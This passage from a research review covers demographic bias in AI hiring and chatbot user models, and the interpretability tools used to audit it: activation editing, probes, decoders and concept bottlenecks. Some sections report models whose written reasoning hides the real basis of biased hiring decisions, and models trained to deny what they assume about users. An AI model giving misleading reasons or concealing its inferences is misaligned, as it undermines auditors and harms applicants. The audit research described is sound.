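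Later studies extended these findings to newer models and tested remedies. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined a general-purpose image-and-text model. In five datasets, the model missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients, and its gaps between groups were larger than those of board-certified radiologists. It also encoded much more information about race than the radiologists could detect. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that training on altered copies of the images made race harder to detect and predictions fairer, and *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026) reports gains from synthetic images. But retraining changes many things in a network, so a fairer result doesn't prove that the encoding of race had caused the unfairness. In their study of collapsed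 lungs, He and colleagues did edit a representation directly, but they removed information about chest tubes, not race or gender.

### The same résumé under two names

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and made versions of each with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. They asked a language model whether to interview each candidate. The qualifications are identical across versions of a résumé, so any difference in the model's answers comes from the name or pronouns. This effect can be measured without knowing who would do the job well.

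Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs about fairness. Such instructions had worked in earlier studies, and at first they worked here too. In four open-weight models, the racial gap in interview rates was no more than about 2 percentage points.

Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's page, the racial gap in the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the realistic settings, gaps reached 12 points averaged over the four instructions and 15 points with particular instructions.

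Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted it. Pages from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction, and the cause remains unknown.

The gaps also appeared and disappeared with small changes to the prompt. With Meta's page, asking the commercial models to write brief reasoning before answering removed the racial gap. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An employer that tested only one version of its prompt could easily conclude that a model was fair and then create a gap by rewording the prompt.

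Hiding names does not solve the problem either. In another test, the résumés had no names but listed membership in a college's alumni technology network. Karvonen and Marks paired two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same cities and have mostly White students. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The largest gap in this test and a separate one with a highly selective employer was 7.6 points.

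### Reasons that never mention race

Some safety researchers hope to catch unwanted behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Karvonen and Marks tried this in the settings where the commercial models showed a clear gap between demographic groups. They searched the written reasoning for keywords and also had GPT-4o review it, but neither method found any mention of race or gender.

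They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at length, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed between versions. None of the reasoning for these decisions acknowledged the candidate's race or gender.

One pair shows how weakly the model's stated reasons were connected to its decisions. The same résumé, with about 20 years of mostly military and government experience, led to an interview for "Tamika Williams" and a rejection for "Todd Baker". In both cases the model's text listed the military background and the résumé's format as possible concerns. But the text about Williams also described the core skills as transferable, while the text about Baker gave the lack of experience at a modern technology company as a reason to doubt that he belonged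 in the top tier. An auditor would need to compare the two explanations to find the problem, because each would look reasonable alone.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on problems too hard for a model to solve without it. In résumé screening, though, a model can easily produce a plausible argument for either answer. In a small exploratory analysis, they found features related to race and gender in the models' later layers, but the written reasons didn't mention either. They tested too few models to draw a firm conclusion.

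### What editing the model adds

Karvonen and Marks applied affine editing (the midpoint edit) to the four open models to remove the gaps. They took the directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented scenarios. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5 points.

The gap shrank when the edit removed differences along the race direction, so the decisions must have depended on something that varies along it. A probe could not have shown this. The college test suggests that this something was related to race rather than only to the colleges' prestige, because the race direction came from scenarios that had nothing to do with these colleges, and removing it still shrank the gap. This experiment can't rule out that the direction also carries other things a model associates with race, such as social class.

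The edit had drawbacks, which varied by model. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) | Accepted before (%) | Accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
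| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap entirely by accepting more White candidates would raise the average by only 6 points, and the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general. An employer using the edited model would have to check how many people it accepts as well as whether it treats groups alike.

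### An edit that failed on a bulleted list

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tried to edit race out of two much smaller models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B. They invented applicants, each described by a name and a few facts, such as a grade average and the number of recommendation letters. Gemma admitted 62% of university applicants with White names and 50% of equally qualified applicants with Black names. Instructions did not help. The inequality in Gemma's hiring decisions more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate, and other wordings made it reject everyone.

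Nguyen and Tan used a causal test to search for a subspace, a set of directions, rather than averaging activations to find one direction. They ran the model on two applicants and copied the contents of the subspace from the first run into the second. If the subspace encodes race, the model should decide as it would if the second applicant had the first one's name. With a subspace of 500 dimensions out of Gemma's 2,048, the model made the expected decision up to 85% of the time.

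Replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across races cut the measure of inequality by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Afterwards, Gemma admitted between 57.5% and 62.75% of each group. This measure is easy to misread, though, because a model that rejects everyone gets a perfect score. Deleting 500 random dimensions made the model reject everyone.

Editing the subspace from the admissions task also reduced inequality in hiring, from 7.28 to 2.67, although deleting random dimensions did nearly as well, reducing it to 3.95. When Nguyen and Tan presented the admissions facts as a bulleted list instead of sentences, the edit became unusable because it cut the share of applicants admitted from 41% to 4%. For LLaMA, the edits worked in admissions but not in hiring, and did not carry over to other settings.

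A further test raises doubts about whether these models have a single representation of race. When the prompt stated the applicant's race instead of giving a name, the unedited Gemma admitted 57% of Black applicants and 19% of White applicants. White applicants, whom it had favoured when given names, now had the lowest admission rate.

Karvonen and Marks knew of this failure, so they took their directions from one kind of text and tested them on another. Their edit transferred well. This may be because their models were far larger, because they edited every layer instead of one, or because they removed one direction per attribute instead of altering 500 dimensions. No experiment separates these explanations, so a company using such an edit needs to test it on its own prompts, and again whenever those prompts change.

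### Anonymised résumés

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, studied the cues to race and gender that remain in a résumé after an employer removes the name. They had a language model write a résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements from Singapore. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. Each résumé had five versions for each of the eight groups and one version without these details, for a total of 4,100 résumés.

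The models whose guesses Tan and colleagues report easily identified both ethnicity and gender. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of a group that a model finds with the share of its guesses that are right, were between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. The models inferred ethnicity almost entirely from languages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 with all the details present and 0.130 with none, and listing the languages alone restored its score. For gender, the models relied on several weaker clues. The gender score was 0.474 with languages only, and rose to 0.774 with activities, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies. Human volunteers did about as well when they saw all the details.

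Tan and colleagues then had 18 models make hiring decisions. In one setting, a model compared each version with the plain résumé. In the other, it scored every version from 1 to 100, and the versions with the top score for a job made the shortlist. The average gap between the best- and worst-placed groups was about 6 percentage points in both settings. Chinese men most often came first, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to come last. A model that ignored the added details would have given all 41 versions for a job the same score. On average, a group reached the top score for only about 30% of jobs, so even small score differences would often decide who made a shortlist.

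A robotics club might be relevant to a job, so some of this may not be bias. In a stricter test, four of the models compared résumés for jobs with no language requirement. The résumés differed from the plain version only in the line listing languages. All four models chose the version with Chinese languages most often. The gap between the most and least successful groups ranged from less than 1 point for a Mistral model to 13 points for GPT-5 mini.

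This proves that the language line changes decisions, but not that it does so because a model infers ethnicity. A model could favour Mandarin because it is useful for business in Singapore. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to remove the ethnicity direction inside a model and see whether the preference for Mandarin remained, much as Karvonen and Marks did with colleges. An employer may not care about the difference, since candidates of one ethnicity would lose out either way.

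Asking for a short explanation before the decision did not reduce the gap between groups on average. The gap rose slightly in both settings, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in one and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the other, but the uncertainty is too large to conclude that explanations widened it.

The groups that gained in Singapore differed from those that gained in the American résumés. Chinese and Caucasian men did best in Singapore, while Nguyen and Tan found an advantage for White names in Gemma, and Karvonen and Marks found an advantage for Black and female candidates. An auditor who looked only for discrimination against the groups that human employers have usually disadvantaged would miss some of these gaps.

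### A direction for expertise

A model could also treat groups differently through its estimate of a relevant trait, such as competence. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such an estimate in two Gemma models and one Llama model. They averaged each model's activations over sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years", then subtracted the average over beginners' sentences to get an expertise direction. A person's expertise score is how far the model's activations lie along that direction.

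Adding this direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, changed how often the model recommended hiring the candidates on 111 résumés.

| Model | Direction subtracted (%) | No edit (%) | Direction added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

In a separate task, users asked questions about their work and mentioned their gender, race or income. The expertise scores differed between groups, and the pattern varied by model. In Gemma-2-2B, scores were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while in Gemma-2-9B they were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers changed with income but hardly changed with race or gender, so testing the answers alone would have missed most of the differences inside the models.

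Together, these findings do not show that hidden differences in perceived expertise affect hiring. Fuentes and Mueller found no significant differences between groups in hiring rates or expertise scores in the hiring task. Gemma-2-2B's average scores, for instance, ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. However, the hiring rates were imprecise. With 111 résumés per group, the margin of error for that model was about 9 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a gap of the size that Karvonen and Marks found.

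A large edit along a direction can change a model's decisions even if the small differences that occur naturally between applicants do not. In Llama-3-8B, adding the expertise direction made hiring more likely, yet the candidates the model rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it hired. To find out whether a direction explains the decisions a model normally makes, researchers have to remove the natural differences between applicants along that direction and see which decisions change.

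### From test résumés to hiring products

None of these experiments examined a hiring product as an employer would use it. Karvonen and Marks gave the models little information about the jobs and considered only two races and two genders. Tan and colleagues used résumés written by a language model, with details chosen to be recognisable, and warn that their results are not estimates of how much discrimination occurs in practice. Developers have also replaced many of the models in these studies, and a gap that depends on a few lines of a prompt may not appear in the newer models.

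*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) describes a test closer to a system in use. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues work for Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash partly because the platform already used it. They generated 10,800 freelancer profiles covering every combination of characteristics, and had the model score each profile against 16 project descriptions. Because the characteristics varied independently, they could calculate how much each one affected the score. Experience and activity on the platform mattered most. Names that suggested a woman or an Arab man made very little difference on average.

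However, signs of competence counted more for some groups than for others. Comparing average scores could miss this, because a group might benefit more than others from one qualification and less from another. Hoffmann and colleagues scored invented profiles and did not test the recommendation system that decides which freelancers a client sees.

Many employers can't make an edit like Karvonen and Marks's because it requires access to a model's weights, which companies that rent a commercial model don't have. They could still run past applications through their own system twice, changing only the names, and measure the difference in results. Outsiders can send employers pairs of matching applications, as economists have long done to study human recruiters, but they see only the final response. The applicants who have sued the hiring-software companies Eightfold and Workday could not tell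 from a rejection alone whether a model had inferred their race, a recruiter had overruled the model, or anyone had read its score.

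## Experiments on what chatbots infer about their users

A chatbot's user model is its internal representation of the person it is talking to. It can include attributes the person never mentioned, and these can shape the chatbot's answers. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. If the chatbot gives the rate for the euro, it has treated the user as French.

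To check such an inference, an auditor can compare the person's true attribute with the model's revealed belief and with the output of a decoder applied to the model's activations. The revealed belief is the assumption about the person that the model's answers reflect, whether or not it is true. A decoder is any tool that turns activations into a statement about the person, and a probe is the simplest kind. The table shows three ways these can differ for a male user.

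| True gender | Revealed belief | Decoder's reading | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Female | Female | The chatbot is wrong about the man, and the decoder shows it |
| Male | Female | Male | The decoder is right about the man but wrong about the chatbot |
| Male | Male | Female | The decoder is wrong about both |

An auditor who scored the decoder against the man's true gender would count the top row as an error and the middle row as a success, which is backwards if the goal is to learn what the chatbot assumes.

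### A dashboard for the user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tested how people react to seeing a chatbot's guesses about them. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They could not find suitable real conversations with labelled users, so they generated 13,900 conversations with language models playing the users. Linear probes trained on these conversations identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy in conversations held back for testing.

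Chen and colleagues then edited the activations to see whether the answers changed. For each attribute, they asked the chatbot 30 questions and edited the user model in two opposite directions for each question, such as older and younger. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the edits at least 93% of the time. Some of the changes were harmful. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights before the edit, but after an edit toward low socioeconomic status it said that no direct flights were available.

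The dashboard, TalkTuner, displayed the four readings beside the chat and let users change them. Eight men and eleven women tried it, most of them students or researchers. After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, they were correct 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, though the group is too small to show how general that gap is.

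One man asked for outfit advice and got suggestions for dresses while the dashboard displayed him as female. Chen and colleagues several times saw a probe that was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's behaviour, though they did not count how often this happened. A woman in the study found that she got better answers after setting her gender to male.

A conversation written by a model playing a wealthy user tends to mention many expensive things, so a probe trained on it may learn to detect those mentions instead of the user's wealth. Viégas (2024), one of the researchers on the project, raised this problem in a talk with the example "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe classified the user as wealthy, but it could have been responding to the name of the car. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports user models in several open chatbots and evidence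 that these user models affect the chatbots' answers.

### Names, jobs and sports

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, designed their training data to distinguish the user's own attributes from others the user mentioned. In 2,500 synthetic dialogues, the user stated their gender, race and class, and mentioned someone else with different attributes. A typical user was poor and had a rich neighbour, so a probe that only detected the word "rich" would misclassify the user.

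The researchers trained probes on four open models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B from the United States. Guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored above 0.98 for the three larger models and above 0.92 for OLMo.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then applied these probes to messages in which users gave only a name, a job or a preference. For Magistral, the probes scored 0.989 at matching first names to their most common gender in US census records, and 0.984 at matching last names to their most common race. They also compared the probe readings for 50 jobs with US workforce statistics. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the jobs are in the same order in both.

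| | Qwen3 | GPT-OSS | Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender reading and share of women in the job | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.785 |
| Class reading and hourly wage | 0.396 | 0.701 | 0.430 |

A model whose readings closely match the statistics for each job can still be wrong about individual people. In another comparison, of 11 jobs, GPT-OSS's activations placed nursing furthest toward the female end. That guess is right for most nurses, but a man who mentions that he is a nurse is likely to get the same reading. The models probably learned these associations from their training text. In a sample of OLMo's training data, which is public, the share of women among people described as doing each job correlated with OLMo's gender readings at 0.795.

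To see whether such cues affect advice, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave OpenAI's GPT-5 pairs of jobs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, and asked which the user should try. When the user asked "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 refused more than 98% of the time and requested more context. When the prompt instead mentioned a sport the user played, formatted as a saved chatbot memory, GPT-5 answered. It recommended the male-stereotyped job in 82.7% of cases after a male-associated sport and in 62.5% after a female-associated one. The lower figure is somewhat uncertain because the chart's caption could mean that 62.5% of recommendations after a female-associated sport were for the female-stereotyped job, which would make the gap about 45 percentage points instead of 20.

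On either reading, mentioning a sport changed the career advice, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 inferred the user's gender. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could not examine GPT-5's activations, and a model might connect boxing with carpentry because both take strength. They did edit the open models' activations, and moving them along the gender direction changed which first name a model guessed for the user. But asking a model to guess something about the user is a much easier test than asking it about careers. The GPT-5 result does show that a refusal to discuss gender openly is poor evidence that a chatbot treats men and women alike.

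### When users say who they are

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether users can prevent a wrong inference by stating the facts at the start. They used 14,000 conversations built from templates, with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating an identity, and then asked for advice in six rounds. The topics were foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some of them neutral, such as bread, and others stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup.

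When users didn't state their identity, the stereotypes had a large effect on the activations. By the end of a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

When the user asked directly, with "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect questions revealed more. After bringing up stereotypically Asian topics, for example, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

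Stating an identity reduced the effect of the stereotypes but often did not remove it. When white or non-binary users discussed topics that fitted another group, for instance, Gemma's probe predicted that group more often than the one the user had stated. Llama's activations preserved stated identities best, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time when the topics fitted a different gender.

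Some of these errors may come from the probes. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained them only on introductions. In long neutral conversations, the readings for Gemma became increasingly random, and the age probes for both Gemma and Llama drifted toward "child". Gemma's answers are firmer evidence because they do not depend on a probe. When the topics clashed with a user's stated gender, the share of Gemma's answers to indirect questions that mentioned the gender stereotypically associated with those topics rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

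Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the user model by editing the activations. Pushing the activations toward the identity a user had stated worked well in all three models. When they pushed the activations toward "no information" for users who had stated nothing, the answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This remedy therefore helps only people willing to tell a chatbot their race or gender.

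### How to elicit a revealed belief

Choi and colleagues turned the indirect question into a measurement. They add a request to the end of a conversation, such as "What should I wear to my friend's wedding?", and have the chatbot answer it more than once. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, acts as a judge. It reads each answer and chooses from a list the attribute value that the chatbot seems to have assumed, with "none of the above" as an option. Because the order of the list can influence the judge, they repeat the question with the options shuffled. The revealed belief is then a probability for each value:

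p(value) = average probability that the judge chooses the value, over all answers and all orderings

For example, if the judge gives "female" an average probability of 0.9 for one answer and 0.7 for another, the revealed belief in "female" is 0.8.

The added request can distort the result. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female, whatever the user had said earlier. For real conversations, they found only two requests without a strong bias of this kind, one for a Wikipedia-style summary box about the user and one for the user's obituary. These worked only for gender, and only in the 8B version of Llama 3.1. For other attributes, and for the larger 70B version, they had to compare the decoder's output with what users had reported about themselves.

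### How Transluce trained its decoder

Training a decoder takes many examples in which the revealed belief is known. Choi and colleagues generated system prompts (background instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message) that each revealed one of 80 attributes. They paired these prompts with questions whose answers should depend on the attribute. In one example, the system prompt mentioned that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asked how many calories to eat per day.

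The researchers kept an example only if the revealed belief matched the attribute in the system prompt and was stronger than the belief without that prompt. The second condition accounts for Llama's defaults, such as its tendency to assume that people live in the United States. For the 8B model, 78,964 of 399,232 examples, about a fifth, met both conditions.

The decoder starts as a copy of Llama. Choi and colleagues ran the original model on an example and recorded its activations over the user's question, but not the system prompt. They inserted these activations into the copy and added a plain-English question about what the model believed. Then they adjusted a small set of extra weights until the copy tended to answer correctly. A question about calories does not state how often someone exercises, so the decoder had to rely on information from the system prompt that the activations carried.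 They trained the main version on 74 attributes and tested it on the remaining six, including gender.

### Results on real conversations

The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and people who also completed a survey about themselves. Choi and colleagues report these rates of agreement for gender in the 8B model.

| Comparison | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Decoder's reading and the user's true gender | 61 |
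| Llama's answer when asked directly and the user's true gender | 56 |
| Decoder's reading and Llama's revealed belief | 73 |

The decoder predicted the chatbot's revealed belief about a user's gender better than it predicted the user's true gender, as a decoder of the chatbot's beliefs should. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on users' true genders. This matters because researchers usually train probes on the true attribute, as an auditor would when fitting a gender probe to a bank's customers.

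Even so, more than a quarter of the decoder's readings contradicted the chatbot's behaviour. The conversations were also relatively easy, because Choi and colleagues kept only those in which the summary box and the obituary implied the same gender.

These percentages do not show how often Llama was right about its users. Suppose they describe the same 100 people, all male or female. The decoder gets 61 people's gender right and matches Llama's belief for 73. If all 61 are among the 73, Llama is right about 88 people: those 61, plus the 27 for whom the decoder is wrong and disagrees with Llama. If the 61 and the 73 overlap as little as possible, they share 34 people, and Llama is right only about those. To find out whether the chatbot's beliefs are true, an auditor has to compare them directly with the facts.

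The decoder for the 70B model matched users' true gender 47% of the time, about as often as a coin toss between male and female would. Asking the model directly gave a match 26% of the time with open questions and 6% with multiple choice. The 47% does not measure how well the decoder read the model's beliefs, because Choi and colleagues had no revealed beliefs for this model on PRISM. They did have them for the synthetic data, and there the 70B decoder read its model's beliefs better overall than the 8B decoder did, although the examples differed.

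### Whether the reading affects the answers

Choi and colleagues tested whether the chatbot uses the information the decoder detects. They adjusted the chatbot's activations until the decoder's prediction changed, for instance from "female" to "male", and then put the edited activations back into the chatbot. When the decoder read every layer, the chatbot's behaviour usually changed too. A version that read only layer 15 was about as accurate, but edits that reversed its prediction had much less effect on the chatbot.

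Choi and colleagues also tried edits that did not involve the decoder. An analysis of Llama's circuits had identified groups of 8 to 26 neurons that influenced whether it treated a user as being from France, India or South Korea. As they increased the strength of one group, the chatbot's behaviour shifted toward the corresponding country, and so did the readings of both decoders. This is the strongest evidence that the decoders read the chatbot's internal state, because the user's words stayed the same.

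The decoder's answers come without reasons, however. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, another Transluce study, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) try to make such answers traceable. An encoder reduces the activations for each word or word fragment to the 16 most active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder receives only those concepts. The encoder never receives the question, so it cannot select concepts to suit a particular answer. The concepts are unnamed at first, and a separate automated process describes each one based on the text that activates it most.

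With enough training, this system identified users' gender and age about as well as a decoder that saw all the activations, although neither had been trained on questions about those attributes. In one example with a female user, the relevant concepts included one for words like "she" and "girl". In an example with a male user, they were the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appeared in the prompt. An auditor can at least see that the system based this inference on concepts for men's names. But the chatbot itself may rely on information that the encoder discarded, because the concepts limit only what the decoder can use.

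### Whether the decoder reads the chatbot or the text

A decoder that answers in words is a language model with its own knowledge and stereotypes. If it can recover what the user wrote from the chatbot's activations, it can infer the user's gender from that text without detecting any inference the chatbot made. When the decoder is a copy of the chatbot, the two inferences will often agree, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that the decoder detected the chatbot's inference.

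Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, show that decoders can pass many of the usual tests in this way. On a set of questions about facts such as a country's currency, a trained decoder with access to Llama's activations answered 64% correctly, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the original text. The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction did about as well as the decoder's on most of the tasks.

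In a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people, trained a model on facts about them, and gave a decoder the model's activations from prompts that did not state those facts. When the facts fit the names, so that each person's country was one where their name is common, the decoder identified the country correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With invented countries and foods, it never gave a correct answer.

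They also reversed the test by training the decoder, but not the model under examination, on the facts. There was then nothing for the decoder to find, yet it gave the "correct" answer to between 12% and 45% of questions, depending on the topic. Each topic had ten or fewer possible answers, so some of these were lucky guesses. Even so, the decoder's output attributed facts to the model that the model had never learned.

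In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this criticism by training decoders on more varied material. The training set of about a million examples included questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and passages where the decoder had to predict the words before or after. They repeated the shuffled test with their own set of invented people. In the open models, the share of correct answers rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training. In Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. The prompts contained only names, so the decoder could not have found the facts by reconstructing the text.

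Another of their tests comes closer to examining a user model. It used versions of Gemma that other researchers had trained to answer every user as if the user were one particular gender, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the hidden gender more often than earlier methods of reading activations did. A version of the oracle with narrower training identified it 91% of the time at its best learning rate and 65% at the next best.

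These results show that a decoder can recover information that is in the model but not in the text, though they don't make any single answer trustworthy. At 14% accuracy, about six in seven answers are wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guess without indicating uncertainty. Someone who used such a decoder to find out what a chatbot had inferred about a particular customer could not tell whether the answer came from the chatbot's activations or from the decoder's own stereotypes.

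Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a different kind of training, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Both learn from how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. This penalises descriptions that leave out important information. It may not fully answer Li's objection, though, since a description that mostly repeated the user's message could also help the second model rebuild the activation.

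### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that fitting a decoder more closely to the chatbot under audit can make the decoder worse. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it, using five words such as "leaf" and "moon". They then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy.

In the clearest comparison, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret recovered it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on either word tended to miss that word and find the other. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, and all the oracles were less accurate on those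 copies.

A probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations far more often than chance. Removing what the oracle had learned in its middle layers (18 to 23) did the most to restore the word to its answers. The oracle had apparently learned to leave out information that was present throughout its training.

Bersia and Gaintseva tested one model and five words, so nobody yet knows whether the same happens with gender or age. If it does, a decoder trained on a chatbot that treats every user as a man could fail to reveal that assumption. An auditor with access to a version of the chatbot from before it acquired the assumption could train the decoder on that version instead.

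## Experiments on intermediate outputs written for people to read

Decoders are meant to put a model's activations into words after the model is built. A developer can avoid that step by designing a system with readable intermediate outputs, such as named concepts, a written summary or an explanation of its reasoning. An auditor still has to check whether those outputs contain everything the decision depends on.

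### Concepts first, then the decision

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts and makes its decision from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. For the X-rays, the model scored ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and used the scores to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. For the birds, it predicted 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, and used the predictions to choose among 200 species.

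Such a model has a concept layer, which turns the image into concept scores, and a decision layer, which turns the scores into a grade or a species. Koh and colleagues trained the two in three ways. In independent training, the decision layer learns from the true concepts that people recorded. In sequential training, it learns from the finished concept layer's predictions, including the mistakes. In joint training, both layers learn together to minimise

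error on the decision + λ × error on the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With a small λ, the model can let its concepts drift from their names if that improves its decisions.

| Training | X-ray error (grades) | Bird species wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 |

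Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays but reduced it somewhat on the birds. The bird models also identified the concepts more accurately, getting about 3% wrong, compared with about 9% for linear probes for the same concepts in an ordinary network.

The main attraction is that a person can correct the model. A radiologist who sees that the model has scored an image flaw as a bone spur can change the bone spur score and see the grade change. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

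However, in a jointly trained model with a λ of only 0.01, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse. The model's decision layer had apparently learned to rely on something in the scores other than the concepts.

### What else a concept score can carry

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested for this extra information by training X-ray models with only one concept each. A decision layer given only the true value of the tenth concept had an error of 0.80. The jointly trained model, which had to predict that concept from the image, had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. A predicted concept can't be more informative than its true value unless the prediction also carries other information, which researchers call leakage.

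A made-up example shows how leakage can mislead an auditor. A lender's model has a concept called "irregular income", which it reports as present whenever the score is above 0.5. All 1,000 applicants do have irregular incomes. The 500 who live in one district score 0.60, and the 500 who live in another, where past borrowers defaulted more often, score 0.62. The decision layer refuses anyone above 0.61, so it refuses everyone in the second district and no one in the first.

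The lender is refusing people because of where they live, even though the concept is correct on every file and a report rounded to one decimal place would show 0.6 for everybody. Correcting the concept would make matters worse. If an employee confirmed that someone in the first district had an irregular income and set the score to 1, the model would refuse a person it had been about to approve.

This can also happen without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no fours or fives. The true answer was always no, so the concepts could not help tell odd digits from even ones. A second network that received only the two scores still told odd from even 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The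 scores reflect how much each image looks like a 4 or a 5, which varies from digit to digit, and the second network learned to use those differences.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage is hard to notice because, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, it does not directly harm a model's performance. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose a score for it:

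leakage = I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y)

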